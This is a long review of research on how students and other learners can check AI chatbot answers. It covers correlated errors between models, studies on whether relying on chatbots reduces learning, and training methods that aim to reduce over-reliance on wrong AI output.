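Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and some checks require almost no knowledge of the subject. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends teaching students to use evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot, such as tests, documentation and measurements. Checks differ in how much a learner must know to use them and in which errors they can miss.

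| Check | What the learner must know | What the learner can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | How to run it | Failures on inputs they didn't try |
| Substituting a solution into an equation | Arithmetic | Missing solutions and faulty reasoning |
| Opening a citation | How to find and read the source | Weak or one-sided evidence |
| Judging a diagnosis | Which conditions fit, and how likely and dangerous each is | An alternative they didn't consider |
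| Judging a proof strategy | What the method can prove | A false step towards a true conclusion |
| Noticing an omission | What a complete answer contains | Exceptions they have never heard of |

A chatbot might say that the Python code `a = [1, 2]; b = a; b.append(3); print(a)` prints `[1, 2]` because `b` is a separate copy of the list. A student who runs the code sees `[1, 2, 3]` and knows at once that the answer is wrong, even if they don't know that both names refer to the same list. Running code is less conclusive when the chatbot has written a whole function. A function that averages exam marks may work on every list the student tries but crash on an empty one, and it takes some programming experience to think of trying an empty list.

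Substitution works the same way for equations. If a chatbot claims that *x* = 2 solves *x*² = 4*x*, the student can put 2 into both sides and get 4 and 8, so the claim is false. If the chatbot instead divides both sides by *x* and gives *x* = 4 as the only solution, the answer passes the check because both sides equal 16. But *x* = 0 is also a solution, and substituting 4 doesn't reveal it, so a student who relies on this check will accept an incomplete answer.

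A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes reached the right answer to a physics question through flawed reasoning. This may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but a student trying to learn from the explanation can come away with a misconception.

A learner can catch references that don't exist by trying to open them. Of the 15 students interviewed for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, 8 had encountered such references. Checking that a real source supports the claim takes more care. For example, *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* gives a misreported figure of 59 percent for models abandoning correct answers, and cites a real study for it. A reader can find the mistake without being an AI researcher, but has to read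 past the abstract. Judging whether the study was well designed takes more knowledge.

Diagnosis is different because looking things up can confirm the wrong answer. Suppose someone has pain and swelling in one calf after a long flight, and a chatbot says it is probably a muscle strain. A reliable website will confirm that strains cause calf pain. A doctor would want to rule out a blood clot first, because a clot also fits the swelling and the flight, and it can be fatal. The patient could find this online too, but only by searching for other causes of the symptoms instead of for muscle strains.

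Proofs can mislead a careful student in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot tries to prove that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of four, such as 5, 13 and 17. It assumes there are only finitely many, multiplies their product by four and adds one. The new number is also one more than a multiple of four, and none of the listed primes divides it. The chatbot concludes that the number must have a new prime factor of the same kind, which contradicts the assumption.

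The conclusion is true, and the student can confirm it in any number theory textbook, but the last step of the argument fails. If the list contains only 5, the new number is 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 are one *less* than a multiple of four. The student won't think of testing that step unless they already suspect it. A similar argument works for primes that are one less than a multiple of four, so having seen the correct proof may make the false one more convincing.

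Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because everything the answer does say is correct. A student who has measured twenty patients' blood pressure before and after a treatment might ask a chatbot how to test whether two averages differ. The chatbot correctly explains the standard *t*-test for two separate groups but doesn't mention that measurements of the same people need a different version. The student can verify each sentence and still analyse the data wrongly. Asking "when does this not apply?" is a useful general habit, but the student must still recognise which exception fits their data. The observers in *AI in the Classroom* saw ChatGPT give incomplete answers more often than false ones.

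Whether McPeck or Ennis is right therefore depends partly on which errors a learner meets. General habits will catch an invented reference, and logical reasoning may catch a fallacy, but neither is enough for a patient to know which other disease to consider. People also seem least likely to make the hardest checks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

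### Can a second AI do the checking?

Asking another AI is easy because it takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. Asking the same AI again is a poor test because it can repeat the same mistake. Before their survey, Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each. It answered 11 of them correctly every time, but on two others it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times.

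Checking an answer with a second model helps more if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on one question in ten. If their errors were independent, matching answers would be right about 99 percent of the time. If the second model repeated half of the first one's errors, matching answers would be right only about 94 percent of the time. That is still better than the 90 percent a student would get from one model, but the gain is far smaller than they might think.

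Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A second opinion from the most accurate model available may therefore be less independent than one from a weaker model.

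A trial with 72 doctors suggests that second opinions from AI can still be useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three models from different families had rated the accuracy of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The researchers tested the note and the traffic light together, so it isn't clear how much the other models contributed. The trial's design also favours second opinions, because the other models had no particular reason to share errors the researchers had planted, whereas they might share an error that ChatGPT made by itself.

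When two models disagree, the student knows that at least one is wrong but not which. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the same problem for people choosing between two human experts, and suggested looking at their track records, among other things. But a model's general record is only a rough guide to its answer on a single question. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* found that the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and that there were severe failures on particular questions despite a high average score. Disagreement can still warn novices to check the textbook, a warning that many of the learners in the statistics experiment never got.

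## Does relying on AI keep learners from gaining the knowledge that checking needs?

Catching some of an AI's mistakes may take knowledge of the subject, which students mostly gain through practice, such as solving problems, writing code, and getting stuck and working out why. A chatbot can do much of this work for them, so students who rely on it may practise less and learn less. That would make its mistakes harder for them to notice and give them more reason to rely on it next time.

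In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues explain why they ran their experiment. They argue that users have to check a chatbot's output because they can't easily predict which tasks it will get wrong, but people who never learned the underlying skill may be unable to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) make the same argument about programmers who supervise code written by AI.

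The best evidence on the loop comes from experiments in which people learn with an AI and are then tested without it. These experiments show whether reliance reduces learning. They provide much less evidence on whether people who have learned less go on to rely on AI more, which must also be true for the loop to continue.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Experienced pilots who rely on autopilot may lose their flying skills. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues that suggests a similar loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, after they had used AI routinely.

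First-year students have little skill to lose, but they risk never acquiring it. That may be harder to fix than fading skill, because a doctor whose skill has faded still knows what a careful examination involves, while a programming student who never learned how loops work may not realise there is anything to check in an AI's answer.

The two problems also require different evidence. Researchers have to measure a skill before and after a period of AI use to show that people have lost it. To show that people failed to learn a skill, researchers have to compare learners who studied the same material with and without AI. Most experiments with students are of the second type.

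### Better practice, worse exam results

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

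Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had their books and notes, others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot called GPT Base, and a third group had GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used the same model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. As a second safeguard, the instructions included the correct answer and common mistakes that teachers had listed.

The table shows the average scores out of 100, using the researchers' adjusted estimates of the differences between groups.

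| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better in practice than those with books, then 17 percent worse in the exam. The loss was a modest 5.4 points out of 100, but it followed only one practice period on each topic. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have badly misjudged how much either group had learned.

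The results suggest that GPT Base's mistakes did not cause the harm, although it gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers tested it on the practice problems. On problems where it tended to make reasoning errors, students' practice scores fell, but their scores on the matching exam problems did not fall measurably further. Students most often just asked for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues think that they copied it and missed the practice. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm.

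The trial also offers some weak evidence that students copied answers without reading them closely. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, even though high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. The researchers can't tell whether students were unable to find the errors or unwilling to look.

### The harm does not require a wrong answer

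In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults recruited online worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group. The AI had the correct solutions, so bad advice can't explain the results.

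An earlier experiment with the same kind of problems found a much larger gap, with 57 percent in the AI group against 74 percent in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, while similar people in the AI group stayed in because the AI helped them solve enough problems. The second experiment avoided this by excluding people based on a test they took before anyone had AI.

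People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and the few who reported not using the AI solved 89 percent. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might have asked for answers and also put less effort into the final problems.

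The adults probably did not forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had missed some practice and may have become less willing to try. Those who had asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 7 percent in the control group, although skipping carried no penalty and nobody's pay depended on the score. Across all AI users, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in the first. Liu and colleagues report that a third experiment, on reading comprehension, also supports their conclusion.

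### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin came closer to measuring the skill that checking needs. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on how Trio works, without AI.

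The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap is slightly smaller in the paper itself, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Using AI did not make people significantly faster.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. One likely reason is that the developers without AI had made more errors of their own during the tasks. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

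They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How developers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
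| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent of the developers without AI, so these ways of working seem to have avoided the loss without adding much. People who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes or confirm that their code was right scored lowest. That fits the idea that people learn to find errors by finding them, but developers who were struggling would also have asked for more help. Each row has only two to seven people, who weren't randomly assigned to it, so the table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

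Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that the experiment measures how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. This is a fair objection to applying the results to experienced staff, but students spend most of their time on things that are new to them. A better reason for caution is that Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than a student with an exam or an employee who will need it next week.

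Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) similarly said that learning through AI at work was faster but shallower than reading documentation and working by trial and error. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports more hopeful findings from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers. Some said they had learned new skills with AI, and the paper describes how people's judgement could grow as AI becomes more capable. Both studies rely on people's own impressions of how they learn, which can be wrong.

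### Do students who rely on AI think less?

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over several years of study. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025 to look for longer-lasting habits. The students rated how much they trusted AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated their own reflection (noticing gaps in what they understand), critical thinking, and need for understanding (wanting to know why something works).

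Students who used AI more routinely reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need for understanding. In the fitted model, one standard deviation more use went with scores that were lower by 0.66, 0.41 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. Students who trusted AI more used it more and, through that use, also had lower scores. The exact sizes call for some caution because a few of the printed confidence intervals do not match their estimates. For example, the interval for need for understanding is entirely positive, although the estimate is negative.

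Experience did not seem to protect students. The relationships were not significantly different for those later in their degrees or those who had used AI more. Experience could still protect students slightly, because comparing two parts of a sample of 299 will reveal only fairly large differences. Students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with computers and tolerated risk used AI more and reported less of the three habits.

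Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which they hand over their thinking to AI, get worse at it and then need to hand over more. Their data fit this explanation, but fit others equally well. A student who enjoyed puzzling over problems until they began using ChatGPT every day would give the same answers when surveyed in April 2025 as one who never enjoyed it and took up ChatGPT for that reason. A heavy workload could also lead a student to use more AI and to reflect less, without either causing the other.

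A more elaborate statistical model doesn't solve this. The researchers assumed in advance that trust affects use and use affects thinking, and the model estimates the strength of those effects if the assumption is correct. To learn which came first, someone would have to question the same students repeatedly, ideally starting before they used AI much. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations and recommend studies that follow students over time.

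### When AI help raises unaided scores

Several experiments have found the opposite of the Turkish result. Contractor and Reyes ran one in spring 2025 at Middlebury College, a US liberal arts college. They gave 210 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT with no safeguards, and the rest could use the web but no AI. On a test without aids, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher. The July version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a gain of 7.2 points.

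Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about 40 percent of that immediate gain. Students who had been allowed AI while learning were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules in the test that followed. A week later, the same students were still 3.7 points ahead on a new test. This is better evidence of learning, although the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

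The gain also depended on the student. Those with low grades improved most at first but had lost nearly all of their advantage a week later, while the advantage of those with high grades grew. Students who were already frequent AI users gained more than those who were not, which does not fit well with the idea that routine use erodes the ability to learn. Contractor and Reyes warn that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about these groups.

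Tutors that developers have designed for teaching have done well too:

- In KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, fewer than 200 Harvard students took part in a trial, and they learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class.
- The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that 175 university students and 234 high-school students learned more with its ChatTutor than similar students did with ChatGPT or without AI.
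- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people hints on mathematics problems. Only the hints that ChatGPT had written produced a significant gain over no help.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Among 2,383 participants, the two kinds of tutoring led to equivalent gains.

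Not every positive result is evidence against the idea that relying on AI keeps students from gaining the knowledge they need to check it, because students may still have had the AI during the test, or the comparison group may have had some other form of help. Contractor and Reyes searched 20 papers for randomised experiments with a test taken without AI, a comparison group without AI and usable figures, and only four qualified. Their nine estimates range from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, in the Turkish trial, to a gain of 0.42, with a median gain of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. In this small set, AI help raised unaided scores more often than it lowered them.

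### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones?

Safeguards help but can't fully explain the results, because plain ChatGPT raised scores at Middlebury while a plain chatbot lowered them in Turkey. The effect more likely depends on whether the AI did the work that the test later required. The Turkish students practised the same kind of problem as the exam, so when they copied an answer, they missed the practice they needed. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and concepts, and ChatGPT's explanations could add to what they read. Even if it drafted part of their essay, they were tested on the topic and not on essay writing.

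How much students learn also seems to depend on how they use the AI. At Middlebury, those who mainly asked for explanations or feedback gained 0.32 standard deviations on the test. Those who mainly had ChatGPT draft text handed in better essays, but the improvement was gone when they wrote another alone a week later. Lehmann and colleagues, whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that students who pasted in AI code learned less and those who asked for explanations learned more. Students chose their own approach in all these comparisons, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

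The experiments that assigned students to different tools avoid this problem. In Turkey, GPT Tutor removed nearly all the harm that GPT Base did, and in Copenhagen, ChatTutor did better than ordinary ChatGPT. Tools that make students do part of the work seem to protect learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, likewise warns that general chatbots without such support can harm critical thinking, even though Microsoft sells AI tools.

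Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not settled which conditions change how AI affects learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable differences by discipline, how long students studied with AI, type of task or model version. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) cites another meta-analysis in which the way teachers used the AI made a difference, although nearly all the studies it covered used ChatGPT only as a supplement. These categories do not distinguish students who asked for an explanation from those who asked for an answer.

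Both ways of using AI are common. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 54 percent of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with fractions, where nothing depended on learning, 61 percent of those with AI mainly asked for answers. The loop may therefore apply to some students much more than to others, and a student who usually asks for explanations may just ask for the answer when a deadline is close.

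### Few of these studies tested checking itself

Most of the researchers measured how well people knew the subject, but none gave learners new AI answers to see how many errors they caught.

| Study | What people did without AI | Evidence on judging AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics exam | Indirect: students seem to have copied wrong answers in practice |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions and reading | None |
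| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new library | Closest: finding errors in code |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Questionnaire only | Students' ratings of their own critical thinking |
| Contractor and Reyes | Tests and an essay | None |
| *StudentBench* | GRE questions | None |

Debugging is a large part of checking a program written by an AI. But Shen and Tamkin told people in their quiz to look for errors, and didn't give them a fluent explanation of why the faulty code was right. Someone could do well on the quiz and still accept a chatbot's mistake because they had no reason to look for it.

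In the mathematics tutoring experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback. Students who learn less will therefore probably catch fewer errors, though nobody has measured how many fewer. A loss of five points on an exam might make almost no difference, or it might matter a great deal if students lost the knowledge they needed to notice that an answer looked odd.

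It is also unclear whether small losses add up over a degree. A student who copies answers in October can still revise before a January exam if they realise they need to, but the Turkish students did not realise this. Those who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their results when it had not. At Middlebury, by contrast, students who had been allowed AI judged its benefit quite accurately. They thought it had gained them 0.3 of a question on the ten-question test a week later, when the true gain was about 0.4. Students who had not been allowed AI expected a gain of 2.5 questions.

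## What kinds of training improve judgement of AI answers?

Training in judging AI answers works if it reduces over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) more than it increases under-reliance (rejecting right ones). If a lesson leads students to reject an extra 20 of every 100 wrong answers and also an extra 20 of every 100 right ones, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

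A simple way to measure the difference is to take the share of right answers a student accepts and subtract the share of wrong answers they accept. With *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate, this is

gap = (1 − *u*) − *o*.

A student who accepts everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero. In the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues, the gap was only 11.6 percentage points, so those students had a lot of room to improve. The measure weights both kinds of error equally, which is a simplification, because the harm each does depends on how often the AI is right.

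### A few minutes of reading about ChatGPT

The simplest kind of training is a short text on how chatbots work and where they go wrong. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested such a text on Estonian students in their last year of school. Ten of the 72 schools they invited took part, and 36 students remained after they excluded six who had rushed.

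Nineteen of these students, chosen at random, read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text. They also saw screenshots of its mistakes and got tips on using it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then saw eight mathematics and logic puzzles, each with a real ChatGPT solution. Half of the solutions were wrong. Students decided whether to use each solution, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers.

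| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Gap | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Overall, the students accepted 52.1 percent of the wrong solutions. The full text did not significantly reduce this share, but it significantly increased the share of right solutions that students rejected. Students who read it correctly accepted or rejected about 57 percent of the solutions, compared with 62.5 percent in the other group, so on these figures the text made their judgement worse overall.

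That conclusion is shaky because the study had only 36 students. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because general distrust should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance may well have fallen, since that range includes a fall as large as the 18-point rise in under-reliance.

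Some of the wrong solutions contained obvious nonsense. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. Students don't need to know how a language model works to see that a negative weight is impossible. Taking more time was only a partial remedy, because students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), but those who spent longer on the right ones rejected more of them (.35).

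Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32 percent), compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Training that only teaches people to spot errors would leave many of them unable to find the right answer.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI became less accurate on unfamiliar data, and over-reliance fell. These experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people more specifically when to doubt the AI.

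### Longer lessons and general warnings

A two-hour workshop had better results than the short text. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended the workshop. It covered how chatbots produce text and why they fail. Pupils also practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the reply and revising the prompt if necessary.

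Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the control group. They accepted 74.4 percent of the good prompts, compared with 79.2 percent in the control group. When workshop pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent in the control group.

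In these figures, the gap between good and poor prompts is 22.9 points with the workshop and 12.5 without it. But the workshop's effect on poor prompts was not significantly larger than its effect on good ones (*p* = .228), so the workshop may have made pupils warier of every suggestion. Accepting a prompt also differs from accepting an answer. The pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's replies are better evidence, and they matched the quality of the prompt significantly more closely in the workshop group.

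The workshop also seems to have made it less harmful to reject a good prompt. Pupils in the control group wrote worse final answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but pupils in the workshop group did not. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start.

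General warnings help less than this kind of practice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI output and found that warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. A standard note that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, directing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI misinformation influenced them about as much as before.

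Blanchard and colleagues explain this by separating scepticism, verification and reliance. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. A warning acts only on the doubt, which did little to stop people from accepting mistakes in *Is That Clear?*

### Teaching people where a model fails

A more targeted lesson teaches students which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. Researchers test a model on many questions, look for groups of questions it often gets wrong, describe what each group has in common, and teach people to avoid using the model for similar questions.

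Not every pattern is worth teaching, so Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

- coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors
- error ratio = its wrong answers in the group ÷ its right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, and 12 of those errors are among 30 geometry questions. Geometry's coverage is its share of all errors, 12/40 or 30 percent. Its error ratio is wrong answers divided by right ones, 12/18 or about 0.67. The researchers treated groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching, which means the model gets at least a third of the questions in the group wrong. Teaching a pattern with high coverage but a low error ratio, such as "difficult questions", would lead people to reject many right answers.

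In an earlier experiment, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found that such lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with help from a language model. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because people may know that the AI will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting when the AI would fail.

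The improvement was large, but people saw the same 20 questions both times, and the study had no comparison group that went without the lesson. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. In addition, most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

Such a lesson can backfire in some subjects. Success at predicting the AI's failures rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary mathematics, but fell from 50 to 8 percent for machine learning and from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not fit them. A student who learns that a chatbot is bad at "multi-step calculations" has to decide whether a question involves them, and that can take knowledge of the subject.

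Lessons on which answers to suspect also go out of date. In a set of school mathematics problems, five groups of problems met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6 percent of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one group met it, covering 11.2 percent of errors. If the remaining errors are scattered across topics, teachers have few patterns to teach. Teaching students how to check an answer may then stay useful for longer than teaching them which answers to suspect.

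### Making people think before they accept

Students can also answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer. They can then compare the two and look more closely if they differ. Researchers call this kind of interruption a cognitive forcing function. Other examples include asking users to wait, or to explain why a suggestion might be wrong.

The evidence for these interruptions is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises the research, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, who may need help most.

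In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer questions, read GPT-4o's advice, and then answer again. The questions came from a law school admissions test and a game of guessing how many beans were in a jar. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw it with a note telling them to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or as reasoning that left the reader to work out the recommended answer.

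All three additions could reduce over-reliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less often. Only the note improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions. Working out the answer from the reasoning helped people stick with their own correct answers, but took significantly more time. Everyone, including the group with plain advice, answered first, so the experiment does not show how much answering first helps. Bo and colleagues chose this design because they think people who see a question and the AI's advice together have less reason to engage with the question.

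The type of question people have to think about may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 adults AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as an unnecessary or illogical step. Before judging the result, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

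People who identified assumptions had the lowest over-reliance, and those who considered changes had the highest. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The group that identified assumptions also had the lowest under-reliance, though none of the differences in under-reliance were significant. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, even though that group missed the most errors. Students' opinions of an exercise may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works.

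A further analysis in the same paper contradicts the main result. After adjustment for differences between participants, identifying assumptions was associated with less accurate judgements than doing no exercise. The adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the original, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two as consistent, so they may have reversed the coding of the outcome. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment offers little support for the method.

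### Help that stays inside the chatbot

Several of these measures change the chatbot without changing the student's skills. This limits their value to schools, because students will use other chatbots at home and at work.

Li and colleagues tested two such changes in their follow-up to the statistics experiment: the version with shorter answers and a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of the second chatbot's wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Hedging every answer in the same way doesn't help learners tell which ones to doubt, unlike the wording that Steyvers and colleagues matched to the model's actual confidence.

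Help during the task may even leave people worse at judging alone. Maes (2025) reports an MIT Media Lab experiment on fake news in which an AI gave people evidence and tried to correct their mistaken beliefs. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they had the AI's help, but their ability to judge new items without it declined by 15.3 percent over time. The AI did the evaluating for them, so they had little reason to practise it. Any test of a checking tool in schools should include a round without the tool.

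### Practice needs an answer key

People learn how reliable a chatbot is only if they find out when it was wrong. In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. Students found out the correct answer after each discussion.

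Across the experiments, people who received this feedback followed the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent of the time. People without feedback followed the reliable chatbot 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. Other undergraduates had averaged only 47 percent on these two-option questions, so people could hardly have recognised the unreliable chatbot from their own knowledge.

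Ordinary chatbots are only sometimes wrong, and learning which of their answers are wrong is much harder than learning that a chatbot is always wrong. Still, the results suggest that students who are assigned AI answers to criticise also need to see afterwards which ones were wrong and why. The feedback and payment in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had the effect that successful training should have, but nobody has yet shown that such a gain lasts after the feedback and payment stop.

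### Two methods older than chatbots

Teachers have long trained students to judge unreliable information, and some of their methods are supported by better evidence than the new ones. One is lateral reading, which Wineburg and McGrew observed in fact-checkers. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading in high school government classes in a US school district. Students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes.

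The lessons were about websites, and no one has tested whether they help students catch a chatbot's errors. Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin note in *Rhyme or reason* that information about longer-term effects is limited even for ordinary media literacy lessons.

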